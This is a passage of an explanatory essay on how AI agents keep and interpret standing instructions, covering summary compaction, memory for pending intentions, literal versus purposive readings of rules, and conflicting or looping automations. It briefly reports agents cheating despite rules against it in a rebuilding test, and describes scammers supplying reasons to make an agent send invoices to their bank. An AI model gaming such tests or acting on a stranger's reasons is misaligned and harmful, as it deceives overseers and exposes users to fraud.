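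Stronger models in real use lose fewer instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 coding sessions between people and Claude Code and found that the next summary kept 81% of the 269 requirements users had stated. Summaries left out only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without knowing that it should update the manual whenever it changes a menu.

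The loss also builds up, since each summary draws on the last. In a second test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The models differed widely. A typical summary by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Agents did cheat in some runs, but they began before the first compaction, so the omissions didn't start the cheating.

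An easy precaution is to exempt the user's words from compaction. The software in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt and puts the summary after it. That protects an instruction in the first message but not one the user adds later. Yue's message began "Check this inbox too", so it probably came later.

Wang and colleagues therefore had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting rule to a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. The list held 90% to 95% of the rules. In a test where the model had to choose between obeying and breaking a rule, guessing would give 50% obedience. The model obeyed 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it.

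### Memory for pending instructions

A list that is always in view works for a handful of instructions, but an agent that serves someone for years may collect hundreds and have to choose which to look at. Most memory systems for agents choose by similarity. They turn each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and retrieve the notes closest to the current message. This can miss an instruction because, as the taxi example shows, its trigger may not resemble it at all. On TriggerBench, GPT-4.1 got 60.0% of all tasks right when it read the whole conversation and 51.6% when it relied on similarity search. A system that kept important facts permanently in view got 62.3%.

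It is less clear how often similarity fails. For *Memory That Looks Forward*, Groff (2026) had a language model write 48 dialogues, each with a commitment and a later trigger, without tuning them to be difficult. The commitment ranked in the less similar half of the conversation in only 17% to 29% of the dialogues, depending on the batch. The study is small and its dialogues are invented, but it suggests that TriggerBench's scenarios are harder than most of what users would say. Groff proposes a ledger of open commitments, each with a date or a trigger. When the date or trigger arrives, the ledger moves the related notes up the search results. Its weak point was recognizing triggers by keywords and dates, which failed for 3 of 16 reworded triggers.

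The agent in *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) prepares more in advance. It follows a user's day through smart glasses and stores with each event a description of later situations in which the event might matter. If the user runs out of oat milk, the description might mention being near a grocery store. An agent given the invoice instruction could similarly note at setup that a bill may arrive as a statement, a payment link or a reminder, and compare each new email with these as well as with the word "invoice".

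After finding an instruction, the agent still has to decide whether it applies now. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) store each intention as a record with a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or canceled). At every step, a model adds new intentions and updates those the user has revised. Ordinary code then filters out intentions that can't be due, such as those set for another day. If a remaining trigger depends on a hidden channel, the agent queries that channel first. Finally, the model picks the actions that are due, and the code marks them as done.

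On PM-Bench, this raised DeepSeek-Chat's score from 67.7% to 82.9%, while six conventional memory systems lowered it to between 46.5% and 58.3%. The score of Gemma-E2B, a tiny model, rose from 4.2% to 66.2%. Zhao and Wu conclude that small models can now beat the best published result for large ones, but they use the 65.1% in the PM-Bench abstract as that result. GPT-5.4 actually scored 79.1%, well above Gemma-E2B but below DeepSeek-Chat.

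The three statuses also cause a problem for standing instructions, because the code would mark the intention as done once the agent had forwarded the first invoice, and the instruction would never fire again. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by labeling each intention as one-time or recurring. A one-time intention leaves the list when the agent acts on it, so the agent doesn't repeat finished work, and a recurring one stays.

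Their system also separates evidence that the user wants something done from evidence that it is time to do it. For each intention that might be relevant, the model rereads the earlier messages behind it, looks at the new observation, and chooses to act, look something up, or wait. If a user wants slides sent out after approval, a message about revising the slides prompts the model to consider that intention, but it should wait.

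With this system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 52% to 76% on PM-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 46% to 73%, and GPT-4o from 48% to 70%. The best alternative, a second agent that watches the first and issues reminders, scored 73%, 65% and 69% with the same models. For the two Claude models, Bei's team also let the system learn from the scorer's feedback after each simulated day. They didn't do this for GPT-4o, where the system beat the alternative by only one point. All the scores come from the same simulated week, which has just 81 scored tasks, so a difference of a few points means little.

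Bei and colleagues got more informative results when they disabled parts of the system. Discarding the stored intentions at every new event lowered the Claude models' scores by only about 2 points. Replacing the messages behind each intention with the most recent ones lowered Haiku's score by more than 8 points and more than doubled its false alarms. So in this test, a list of pending intentions helped Haiku less than rereading what the user had originally said.

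An agent with a recurring intention still needs the list of invoices it has already forwarded. Without that list, if it reopens an old email to check a date, it will notice the invoice and send Dana another copy.

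## The wording of a rule and its purpose

An agent that has noticed an invoice still has to decide whether the user meant the rule to cover it. Palekar and colleagues describe a similar problem with a porch light. Someone writes the rule "If it is 11pm, turn off the porch light", stays out late one night and comes home to a dark porch. The system followed the rule exactly, but the user had left out the condition that they would be home by 11.

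Software can't detect this mistake by inspecting the rule, because many people do want their porch light off at 11pm. Three of the eight platforms in the survey let users make this mistake, and the other five prevented it only because they didn't let users combine triggers.

Even the corrected rule, with "and I am home" added, has gaps. After a late night nothing turns the light off, so it stays on until morning unless the user remembers the switch. If the family goes away for two weeks, it stays on the whole time. Presumably the user wants the light on until everyone expected that night has come home, though some people leave a light on throughout a holiday to deter burglars.

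### Rules that cover too much and too little

Frederick Schauer, a philosopher of law, explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why patching a rule rarely solves the problem. A rule-maker cares about one thing but writes the rule about another that usually goes with it. In Schauer's example, a restaurant owner puts up a "No dogs allowed" sign after a dog has annoyed the customers. The sign is over-inclusive because it also keeps out quiet dogs that would bother nobody, and under-inclusive because it doesn't cover the many other things that can annoy diners.

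Let W be the set of cases that the wording covers and P the set in which acting would serve the user's purpose. Then

$$\text{over-inclusion} = W \setminus P, \qquad \text{under-inclusion} = P \setminus W$$

where the backslash means "without". Over-inclusion leads to misfires and under-inclusion to missed firings.

Suppose a user wants newsletters out of the inbox and writes a filter that moves every message containing the word "unsubscribe". Some billing services put an unsubscribe link in everything they send, so the filter also hides a client's invoice. A newsletter whose footer reads "manage your preferences" stays in the inbox. The user could exempt senders in the address book, which would keep the invoice in the inbox but also let through newsletters from known contacts. Each such fix reduces one kind of error and increases the other, because the filter still tests for something that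 only tends to go with newsletters.

A scammer's fake invoice usually falls outside the wording of the instruction "Whenever a client emails an invoice, forward it to Dana," so it isn't a case of over-inclusion. If a stranger sends a bill from an address one letter away from a client's, no client has emailed an invoice. A mail filter that looks for "invoice" in the subject line forwards the fake anyway, because that test only approximates what the user wrote. An agent that checks the sender can reject the email without having to work out the user's purpose.

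### No vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued about cases like these since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated them in the *Harvard Law Review*. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. A judge can simply apply the rule to a case in the core, but has to decide a case in the penumbra on other grounds, because the words don't settle it.

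Fuller replied with a case from the core of the word's meaning. Some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but hardly anyone would think the rule was meant to exclude it. Fuller concluded that people can't tell whether a rule applies, even when its wording is clear, without some idea of what the rule is for. Cars seem like an easy case only because any likely purpose of the rule, such as quiet or safety, would be a reason to exclude them.

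Another of Fuller's examples is a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was waiting at 3 am for a delayed train and nodded off sitting upright. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger broke the law as worded. But if the law exists to stop people from using stations as lodgings, it was meant to apply to the second man rather than the passenger.

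In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are also incomplete. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet matters more than driving there, but not whether it matters more than the pleasure of children with electric toy cars, because that question had never come up. A judge who rules on toy cars therefore can't just look up the aim, and is partly making it more definite.

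The same goes for a user's purpose. The user may never have thought about former clients, for example, before one sends a final invoice. An agent that asks what the user "really wanted" may be looking for an intention that doesn't exist yet, and any answer it gives is a choice made on the user's behalf.

### The case for following the wording

Much of the case for following a rule's wording concerns who gets to decide. Schauer argued that rules are above all a way of allocating power. Someone who writes a rule takes certain decisions away from the person who carries it out. If that person may set the rule aside whenever it fails to serve its purpose, the results are the same as having no rule, and the rule-maker loses the power to decide.

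Schauer accepted that following rules sometimes gives a bad result that judgment would have avoided. The defense is that people who use their judgment also make mistakes, sometimes in ordinary cases that a rule would have handled correctly. In an invented example, 1,000 client invoices arrive and the user would not want 10 of them forwarded. An agent that follows the wording makes 10 errors. Another agent uses its judgment and correctly holds back 8 of those 10, but it also wrongly holds back 2% of the other 990. It is right 98% of the time but makes about 22 errors (2 misfires and 20 missed firings). It is still the better agent if a misfire does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a missed firing. An agent with a lower rate of false exceptions would be better still, but the user can't easily measure that rate.

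OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out several further arguments. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, so the article defends a company's rules for a model and not a user's rules for an agent, but the reasoning carries over:

- Written rules make behavior more predictable and reduce variation between similar cases.
- They let people tell whether something a model did was a bug or intended. A user who sees an unforwarded invoice in the log can tell that a literal agent failed. If the agent makes exceptions, the same gap might be a failure or a sensible decision, and the user has to investigate.
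- A model rarely knows the user's full situation. A rule that seems wasteful may have a reason behind it, such as an auditor who wants a copy of everything.
- If the only rule is to be helpful and safe, people have nothing specific to debate, and the model makes all the decisions.

Anthropic relies more on judgment than OpenAI does, but *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the model's intended values and behavior, also recognizes the advantages of rules. It notes that rules don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them and that they make a model harder to manipulate. This matters for an agent that reads mail from strangers. If the agent makes exceptions for good reasons, anyone can offer it reasons, including a scammer who explains why an invoice has to skip the usual route and go straight to the bank. An agent that interprets instructions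 by their purpose should therefore treat such claims as evidence about the sender and never as permission from the user.

### The case for following the purpose

The classic argument for interpreting a rule by its purpose comes from Aristotle's discussion of equity, or fairness that corrects the law, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case. The lawmaker writes for the usual case, knowing that the result will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle didn't blame the lawmaker for this, because the difficulty comes from the variety of human affairs. When an unusual case arises, he thought the law should be corrected to say what the lawmaker would have said if present, and would have written into the law if they had known of the case.

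Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler used by builders on the island of Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone. The *Rhetoric* has a more concrete example. A law punishes wounding someone with an iron instrument, and a man wearing an iron ring raises his hand against another or strikes him. Under the written law he is guilty of the serious offense, even though its drafters did not have rings in mind.

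This description fits a user who writes a standing instruction. Even with more care, the user couldn't have listed every odd invoice in advance. They also chose an agent over a mail filter, presumably because they wanted something that could handle the odd ones.

OpenAI makes a similar argument in the current Model Spec, from 29 October 2026. It warns that a model which only follows instructions literally will fail in the cases its users did not fully anticipate, which is where they most need its abilities (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Askell and colleagues also worry that training a model to follow a narrow rule even where it helps nobody could affect its character more widely, making it care more about covering itself than about the person it is working for.

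Aristotle's test answers part of the case for following the wording, because it asks what the lawmaker would have said, not what the judge thinks of the law. An agent that applied the test perfectly would not act on its own preferences. The two sides disagree about whether an agent can reliably tell a prediction of the user's wishes from its own view of what would be best. That depends on the model, so the case for following the wording should get weaker as models get better at such predictions. But even a perfect predictor can't find a wish that the user never formed, so Hart's point about incomplete aims remains.

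### How the law reads instructions to human agents

People have long acted on instructions from others who weren't there to explain them, and American law has a test for such cases. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, is a summary of the common law that judges cite, though it is not a statute. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control.

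Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reprints, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands "when the agent determines how to act". If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, the reasonable interpretation is that meaning. Otherwise, it is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instruction in context, including any circumstances the agent has notice of.

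An agent should therefore interpret a standing instruction when it fires. What the user meant at setup is important evidence, but the agent has to read the words in light of what it knows at that point. DeMott (2015), who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, draws the same conclusion in *Defining agency and its scope*, describing the agent's duty as interpreting instructions "in light of the principal's present wishes".

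DeMott also distinguishes agents from fiduciaries such as trustees. A trustee is a substitute who acts in someone's best interests, whereas an agent is an extension of the principal and remains under the principal's control. An agent may therefore depart from the literal words of an instruction because the principal wouldn't want them applied here, but not because the principal would be better off.

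An agent's authority to perform incidental acts covers the ordinary steps toward a task. In Open Casebook's example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but not a game console. Similarly, an AI agent that has to forward an invoice may download it from a link in the email.

Incidental steps can have consequences of their own, though. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a photographer authorizes a business manager to endorse and deposit checks from publishers, and the manager understands that the authority covers nothing else. A line printed on the back of one check makes endorsement a release of all claims against the publisher. The manager may deposit checks but has no actual authority to give up the photographer's claims. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018)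 describes a real case with the opposite result. The court held that the terms on a package of roof shingles, including an arbitration clause, bound homeowners whose roofers had ordered, opened and installed the shingles. An agent that has to click "I accept" before it can download an invoice is in much the same position as the roofers, and the user may never learn what the terms were.

The analogy has limits. Section 2.02 mostly helps courts decide afterward whether an agent's actions bind the principal, and it relies on a "reasonable person in the agent's position". It isn't obvious what that means for software that reads thousands of emails a day and may have no memory of last week. Still, the section offers a well-tested middle position in which the wording matters, but an agent can't justify a plainly unwanted action by the wording alone.

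### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec also takes a middle position. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment where their instructions give no guidance, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform how a model understands what people want. Mowshowitz adds that the model should not overgeneralize from such context or let it override the details of a request.

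The October 2026 version also warns against too much interpretation. OpenAI writes that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model should instead raise considerations the user may have missed and help them reflect. It should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

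That works well in a conversation, but when a standing instruction is triggered, the user usually isn't there to reflect, so an agent that makes an exception has to predict what they would say. The agent can still respect the principle by choosing, where it can, the option that leaves the decision open. For example, it can hold back an invoice to Dana and still send it tomorrow, whereas it couldn't take the invoice back after sending it.

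The October 2025 version of the Spec dealt with unattended work more directly (OpenAI, 2025). It required the user and the model to share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The model had to stay within this scope even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's best interest. Every scope also needed a time limit, after which the model would stop until someone confirmed a new one. The invoice instruction has no time limit, so under that version an agent should have asked for one at setup.

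The same version told models to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones. In OpenAI's example, a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version makes the section on side effects a user-level principle, which the user can explicitly override. That gives a model some reason to take an instruction like "forward every invoice no matter what" literally.

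Claude's Constitution asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the goals behind them. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix a bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. On long autonomous tasks, the document asks Claude to avoid stopping when it can, for instance by making its choices clear and reversible, but to be especially careful just before a destructive action.

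Mowshowitz sees the two documents as diverging, with OpenAI's built on principles and rules of action and Anthropic's on character and virtue. For unattended work, however, both tell the model to use the user's purpose to understand the request and to be cautious about doing anything the user didn't ask for.

### Narrowing a rule and extending it

An agent can depart from a rule's wording by narrowing the rule, which means not acting in a case that the words cover, or by extending it, which means acting in a case that they don't reach. Fuller's judge would narrow the law by releasing the sleeping passenger and extend it by fining the man with the pillow. Many people who accept the release would object to the fine, because nobody had told the man that bringing a pillow was an offense.

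One reason to treat narrowing a rule differently from extending it is that an agent that only narrows never acts outside the cases the wording covers. However badly it misjudges the purpose, the user can work out the worst it might do by reading the rule. An agent that also extends the rule acts wherever it believes the purpose applies, and the user can't read that belief anywhere.

The examples in the model specifications mostly fit this pattern. Claude should mention the extra bugs but doesn't have to fix them. In the 2025 Model Spec, a model may help a user work out how to approach a difficult peer, but must never message the peer on its own initiative.

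But extension doesn't always need the stronger grounds. Suppose a clinic tells its agent, "Whenever the vaccine fridge goes above 8 degrees, text me". At 2 am the sensor reads 8.3, and the agent narrows the rule by not texting, because someone has probably just left the door open for a moment. If the agent is wrong, the vaccines spoil. On another night the sensor stops reporting. The instruction doesn't cover that case, but if the agent extends it and sends a text, the user only has to glance at the phone. When an instruction serves as an alarm, the agent should extend it freely and narrow it only if nearly certain.

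Prohibitions also reverse the pattern. If the rule is "Never send contracts to Dana", narrowing it means sending Dana a contract because this one seems harmless. Reading it broadly means the agent also shouldn't put the contract in a folder Dana can open. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 Model Spec has a similar new note, under which a model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action.

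Extending a rule beyond its wording usually requires stronger grounds than narrowing it, but only because of the usual consequences. Most of the rules people give to AI agents tell them to send, buy, change or delete something. Extending such a rule adds an action that may be hard to undo, while narrowing it usually causes a delay. The agent needs the strongest grounds for whichever choice would do more harm if it had misread the user, and it should give more weight to harm the user couldn't reverse.

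### Four invoices

The table below shows what an agent would do with four emails under each of the two readings of "Whenever a client emails an invoice, forward it to Dana", if it knows the facts in the left-hand column.

| Email | By the wording | By the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A scammer posing as a client sends a bill with new bank details | Don't forward | Don't forward |
| A client that runs a recruitment agency bills for finding Dana's replacement, which Dana doesn't know about | Forward | Don't forward |
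| The office's internet provider, which isn't a client, sends its monthly bill | Don't forward | Perhaps forward |
| A client who usually bills about $4,000 sends an invoice for $40,000 | Forward | Forward |

In the scammer case, the wording and the purpose lead to different results only if the agent is unsure of the facts. Suppose the email comes from the client's real address, which may have been hacked, and the only odd thing about it is the new bank account. An agent that follows the wording will treat it as a client's invoice and forward it. An agent that considers the purpose will give the doubt more weight, because Dana is likely to trust a bill that the user sends, and the user certainly doesn't want to pay a thief.

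The recruitment invoice is the clearest case for narrowing the rule. It fits the rule's wording, but a person asked to forward the invoices would still stop before sending this one. The case easily passes Aristotle's test, and under section 2.02 a reasonable agent wouldn't believe it had authority to send the invoice. Holding the invoice back does little harm if the agent tells the user. If the agent says nothing, the recruitment agency goes unpaid and the user doesn't know why.

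Covering the internet bill would mean extending the rule, and the grounds for that are weak. Perhaps Dana pays all the bills and the user wrote "client" without thinking. Or perhaps somebody else pays the utilities, and this bill would now be paid twice. If the agent has seen the user forward the last six internet bills to Dana by hand, the grounds are much stronger, but they support offering to widen the rule more than widening it unasked. If the agent knows that this user calls everyone who sends a bill a client, the rule as the user meant it already covers the internet bill, because section 2.02 gives priority to a meaning the agent knows.

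The agent should forward the $40,000 invoice, even if it thinks the user would want to see such a large bill first. Holding it back to be safe would add a limit on the amount, which the user could easily have written and didn't. Forwarding the invoice doesn't pay it, and Dana is better placed than the agent to know whether the client has just finished a large project.

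## Rules that conflict or set each other off

Two sensible instructions can cause trouble together. In an example from *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, Bob has one rule that locks the front door at 7 pm and another that unlocks it when he arrives home. He comes back at 8 and assumes the first rule will lock the door behind him. But that rule already ran at 7 and won't run again until the next day, so the door stays unlocked all night.

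Bob wrote the locking rule to respond to an event, the clock reaching seven, but he thinks of it as a rule about a state, the door being locked at night. If the rule means what he thinks, the two rules conflict whenever somebody comes home late. Palekar and colleagues describe a similar pair of rules, and all eight platforms they surveyed let users create such a conflict.

Rules can also form a chain, in which one rule's action triggers another. Suppose a user has a rule that unlocks the door when they get near home, and adds another that turns off the security camera when the door unlocks. If they now walk past the house without going in, the door unlocks and the camera turns off.

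Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* that one rule can set off another through the physical world. If a rule switches off a fan, the room warms up, and that can set off another rule that opens the window when it gets too hot. Neither rule mentions the other's device, so a program that only compares their wording won't find the link. Whether the link exists depends on facts outside the rules, such as whether the fan and the thermometer are in the same room.

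### Mail rules and automatic replies

Outlook, Microsoft's email program, applies a user's rules to each new message in the order they are listed. A rule can include the option "stop processing more rules", which prevents the rules below it from running on any message that matches the rule. Suppose a user has a filing rule that moves mail from Acme, a client, into an Acme folder, and a forwarding rule that sends Dana any mail with "invoice" in the subject. The table shows what happens to an invoice from Acme.

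| Top rule in the list | Does it stop further rules? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | No | Filed and forwarded |
| Filing | Yes | Filed, but Dana never gets it |
| Forwarding | No | Forwarded and filed |
| Forwarding | Yes | Forwarded, but left in the inbox |

The two actions don't conflict, and their order matters only when the stop option is on. A filing rule from three years ago can then keep Acme's invoices from reaching Dana, and a user who inspects only the forwarding rule will find nothing wrong with it.

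The option to stop processing further rules is useful for exceptions. When Dana replies with the subject "Re: Invoice 0417", the forwarding rule matches the reply and sends Dana's own message back to Dana. A rule at the top of the list that stops processing for all mail from Dana prevents this.

Automatic replies can cause worse problems because they can trigger each other. Suppose Dana goes on leave and turns on an automatic reply. A client's billing system emails an invoice, and Dana's mailbox sends the reply. The billing system responds with "Thank you for your message", which triggers Dana's reply again, and without a safeguard the exchange continues until somebody notices or a mailbox fills up.

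The messages can also multiply. If ten subscribers to a mailing list are on leave and their automatic replies go to the whole list, one message produces ten replies. Each reply triggers the other nine mailboxes, producing 90 more, and the next round produces 810. Moore (2004) calls this kind of growth "sorcerer's apprentice" mode in *Automatic E-Mail Responses*.

Moore's RFC 3834 recommends safeguards, including a header field called Auto-Submitted, which marks a message as generated by a program so that other programs can leave it unanswered. It also says automatic responders should not reply to mail sent to mailing lists. Stuart (2004), in *RFC3834*, recommended Moore's document to network operators the month it came out, as something to cite when reminding people about mailing-list etiquette.

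*Sieve Email Filtering* (RFC 5230, Showalter and Freed 2008) adds a vacation command to the Sieve filter language. The command records its replies to each address and doesn't answer the same address again for a set period, normally seven days unless the user chooses another. In Dana's case, the mailbox would answer the invoice, the billing system would send its thanks, and the exchange would end there. The minimum period is usually one day. According to Dovecot's *Pigeonhole Sieve*, an administrator of that mail server can lower it to zero, which lets users answer every message, but Dovecot advises against this.

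The header works only if one program adds it and the other checks for it, while the seven-day memory stops the loop even if only one of the two mailboxes has it. But the memory limits each sender to one reply every seven days, so it suits only replies that are the same each time.

### Termination and confluence

Database researchers studied general versions of these problems in the early 1990s. *Behavior of Database Production Rules* (Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein, 1992) gives methods for checking whether a set of rules is certain to stop, whether it always leaves the database in the same final state, and whether it always produces the same sequence of visible actions. If a set fails a check, the method identifies the rules responsible.

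*An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* (Baralis and Widom, 1994) defines the first two properties for a system that repeatedly picks any rule whose condition is true and carries out its action, until no such rule is left. A set of rules terminates if this process always ends, whatever the data and whatever change started it. It is confluent if the final state never depends on the order in which the system picks the rules.

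Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019), in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, give an example of three rules that don't terminate:

1. If I post a photo on Facebook, save it to my phone's photo library.
2. If I add a photo to the library, post it on Instagram.
3. If I post a photo on Instagram, post it on Facebook.

A photo posted on Facebook sets off rule 1, which sets off rule 2, which sets off rule 3, which posts the photo on Facebook again. Each cycle adds one copy in each of the three places, so ten cycles make 30 extra copies. Removing any one rule ends the loop.

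The usual way to test whether a set of rules must terminate is to draw an arrow from each rule to every rule it can trigger. If following the arrows never leads back to the same rule, the set must terminate. Debray and Hickey point out in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules* that a set with a cycle can also terminate, because some cycles repeat only until the data meet a condition. For example, one rule might check a report whenever it changes, and another might correct any error the check finds. The cycle stops once there are no errors left, provided the corrections don't introduce new ones.

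Another example from Corno and colleagues shows how the result can depend on order. When the user leaves home, rule A locks the door and rule B sets the thermostat to Away. Rule C sets the thermostat to Manual whenever the door locks. C has to come after A, which leaves three possible orders:

| Order | Final thermostat setting |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | Manual |
| A, C, B | Away |
| B, A, C | Manual |

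The user may find the house warm on some evenings and cold on others, with no change in the rules to explain it.

Order can matter even when all the rules pull in the same direction. Baralis and Widom describe a bank with a rule that raises any interest rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. Once the bank has more than 1,000 customers in San Francisco, another rule adds one percentage point to the rate on their accounts, if the balance is over 5,000 and the rate is under 3%. Suppose the 1,001st such customer has just joined, and the bank has not yet run either rule on a San Francisco account with a balance of 6,000 and a rate of 1.5%:

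$$\text{raise first: } 1.5\% \rightarrow 2\% \rightarrow 3\% \qquad\qquad \text{bonus first: } 1.5\% \rightarrow 2.5\%$$

If the bonus rule is applied first, the account's rate is already above 2% and the other rule no longer applies. The customer then gets 30 a year less than in the reverse order, although both rules were meant to raise rates.

The third property, the sequence of visible actions, matters most for agents that write to people. A client who gets a payment reminder just after a thank-you note for the same payment will be confused, even if the accounts end up correct. Corno and colleagues argue, correctly for their own examples, that the order of actions on online services, such as posts and messages, isn't really important because it can't leave a device in a dangerous state.

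All these checks depend on knowing what each action can change. An agent told to "deal with the complaint" might send an email, issue a refund or open a ticket. A cautious analysis would have to assume that this instruction could set off almost every other one, so it would warn about nearly everything.

### Risky recipes and their users

Surbatovich and colleagues measured how often IFTTT rules, then called recipes, could cause harm. They took all 19,323 distinct recipes that users had publicly shared by May 2016 and labeled each trigger and action by who could learn of it and who could cause it. They counted a recipe as potentially unsafe if it passed information to a wider audience or let a less trusted source control something more trusted. One such recipe posts every photo from the phone's front camera publicly on Flickr. Another changes the phone's wallpaper whenever someone posts an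 image to a certain Reddit forum, so anyone with a Reddit account can choose the wallpaper.

By this test, 49.9% of the recipes were potentially unsafe, and 37.0% were unsafe regardless of the user's settings, such as whether a cloud folder was shared. These figures overstate the danger. The most common violation let a reputable outside source, such as the *New York Times* website, affect something of the user's, which the researchers call usually benign.

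They had no data on which recipes individual people ran together, so they simulated users by drawing sets of recipes 500 times. A simulated user with 30 recipes averaged between one and two chains, nearly all of them only two recipes long. More than half of the chains included a potentially unsafe recipe. In one, when someone tags the victim in a Facebook picture, a recipe adds the picture to the victim's phone album, and a second recipe posts everything new in that album publicly on Flickr.

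*How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020) examined 732 rules from 28 people and found that far fewer of them posed a realistic risk than the earlier work had suggested. The participants mostly weren't worried, even after the researchers explained the possible harms.

The survey that includes Bob's door found a similar result with more people. Of its 447 participants, 273 answered questions about patterns that analysis tools flag as faults, four per person. Only 41% said they would always want to avoid rules that can fire together with opposite effects, and 31% said the same about loops. For every pattern, at least 49% said they would "rarely" or "sometimes" like to have it in their home.

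Participants' approval of loops doesn't show that people want them, because some may have approved of a pattern without understanding what it would do. When participants had to pick out the one program in four that contained a given pattern, only 37% found the chain, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, although 58% had called chains easy or very easy to understand. On loops, 81% chose correctly the first time but only 47% did on a second set. Unlike loops, chains are often intentional. For example, a user may want the alarm to turn on when the door locks. An agent that treated every chain as an error would block many useful ones, so it should instead tell the user what the chain will do. For most patterns, a majority of participants said they would like help finding them.

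### Loops inside agents

An agent can also get into a loop by itself, because it repeats a cycle in which the model chooses a step, software carries it out, and the model reads the result. In *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues searched 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for cycles that might never end. Their program reads the code without running it and maps which steps can lead to which. It selects the cycles that repeatedly call a model or a tool, or keep adding to stored text, and then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

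This produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 filtered them down to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of those by hand, in 47 projects. The most common faults were missing limits on retries (17), repeated tool calls (16) and turns in conversations between several agents (14). For example, a virtual assistant from NVIDIA asks its model again whenever the answer is empty. Each time, it adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation, with no limit on the number of attempts.

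The 47 projects are only 0.7% of the sample, but this is a minimum. The researchers found seven more cases when they reviewed the alerts of two other methods, and they left out agents that loop for reasons not visible in the code. However, the study counts loops that could happen and doesn't measure how often they did.

The remedies are time limits, budgets, and caps on turns, retries and recursion (a program calling itself). Most agent frameworks already offer some of these. Hou and colleagues stress that a cap has to cover the path that repeats. Suppose one agent writes a report in at most ten turns, and another reviews it and sends it back. The cap limits the work on each draft but not the number of drafts. The model's own decision to stop doesn't count as a cap, because a confused model may never make it.

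Standing instructions make this harder because a loop can span many separate runs. Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Whenever a pull request changes, fix any problems in it". The fix changes the pull request, which starts a new run. Each run is short and ends normally, so a cap on turns never takes effect. The same problem would arise if two offices had agents that thanked each other for every email. ChatGPT's daily cap on event-triggered runs would interrupt such a loop, but only after hundreds of runs.

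The remedy used for email applies here too. An agent can label its own changes and messages, and the software that starts runs can ignore events with that label. Ignoring all of them would also break chains that the user wants. A less strict version passes a counter from run to run and stops the chain after, say, three automatic steps without a person involved.

### Choosing between conflicting rules

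Before choosing between two rules, an agent should check whether it can follow both. If it unlocks the door for Bob at 8 pm and locks it again once he is inside, it serves the purpose of both rules. In many conflicts between household rules, the reasons for the rules are probably compatible even though the actions aren't.

For the rest, a fixed order lets the user look up which rule takes priority. This works in Outlook because the user can see the list of rules and rearrange it. Instructions that a user has given an agent over several months have no such order unless the software prompts the user to set one, and few people would want to rank thirty instructions.

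When two rules conflict, following the more specific one often matches what people mean. If a user has told the agent to forward client invoices to Dana and Acme's invoices to Lee, an invoice from Acme should go to Lee. But this works only when all of one rule's cases fall within the other's. "Lock the door at night" and "unlock it when someone comes home" overlap only partly, since some nights have no arrivals and some arrivals are in the daytime, so neither is more specific.

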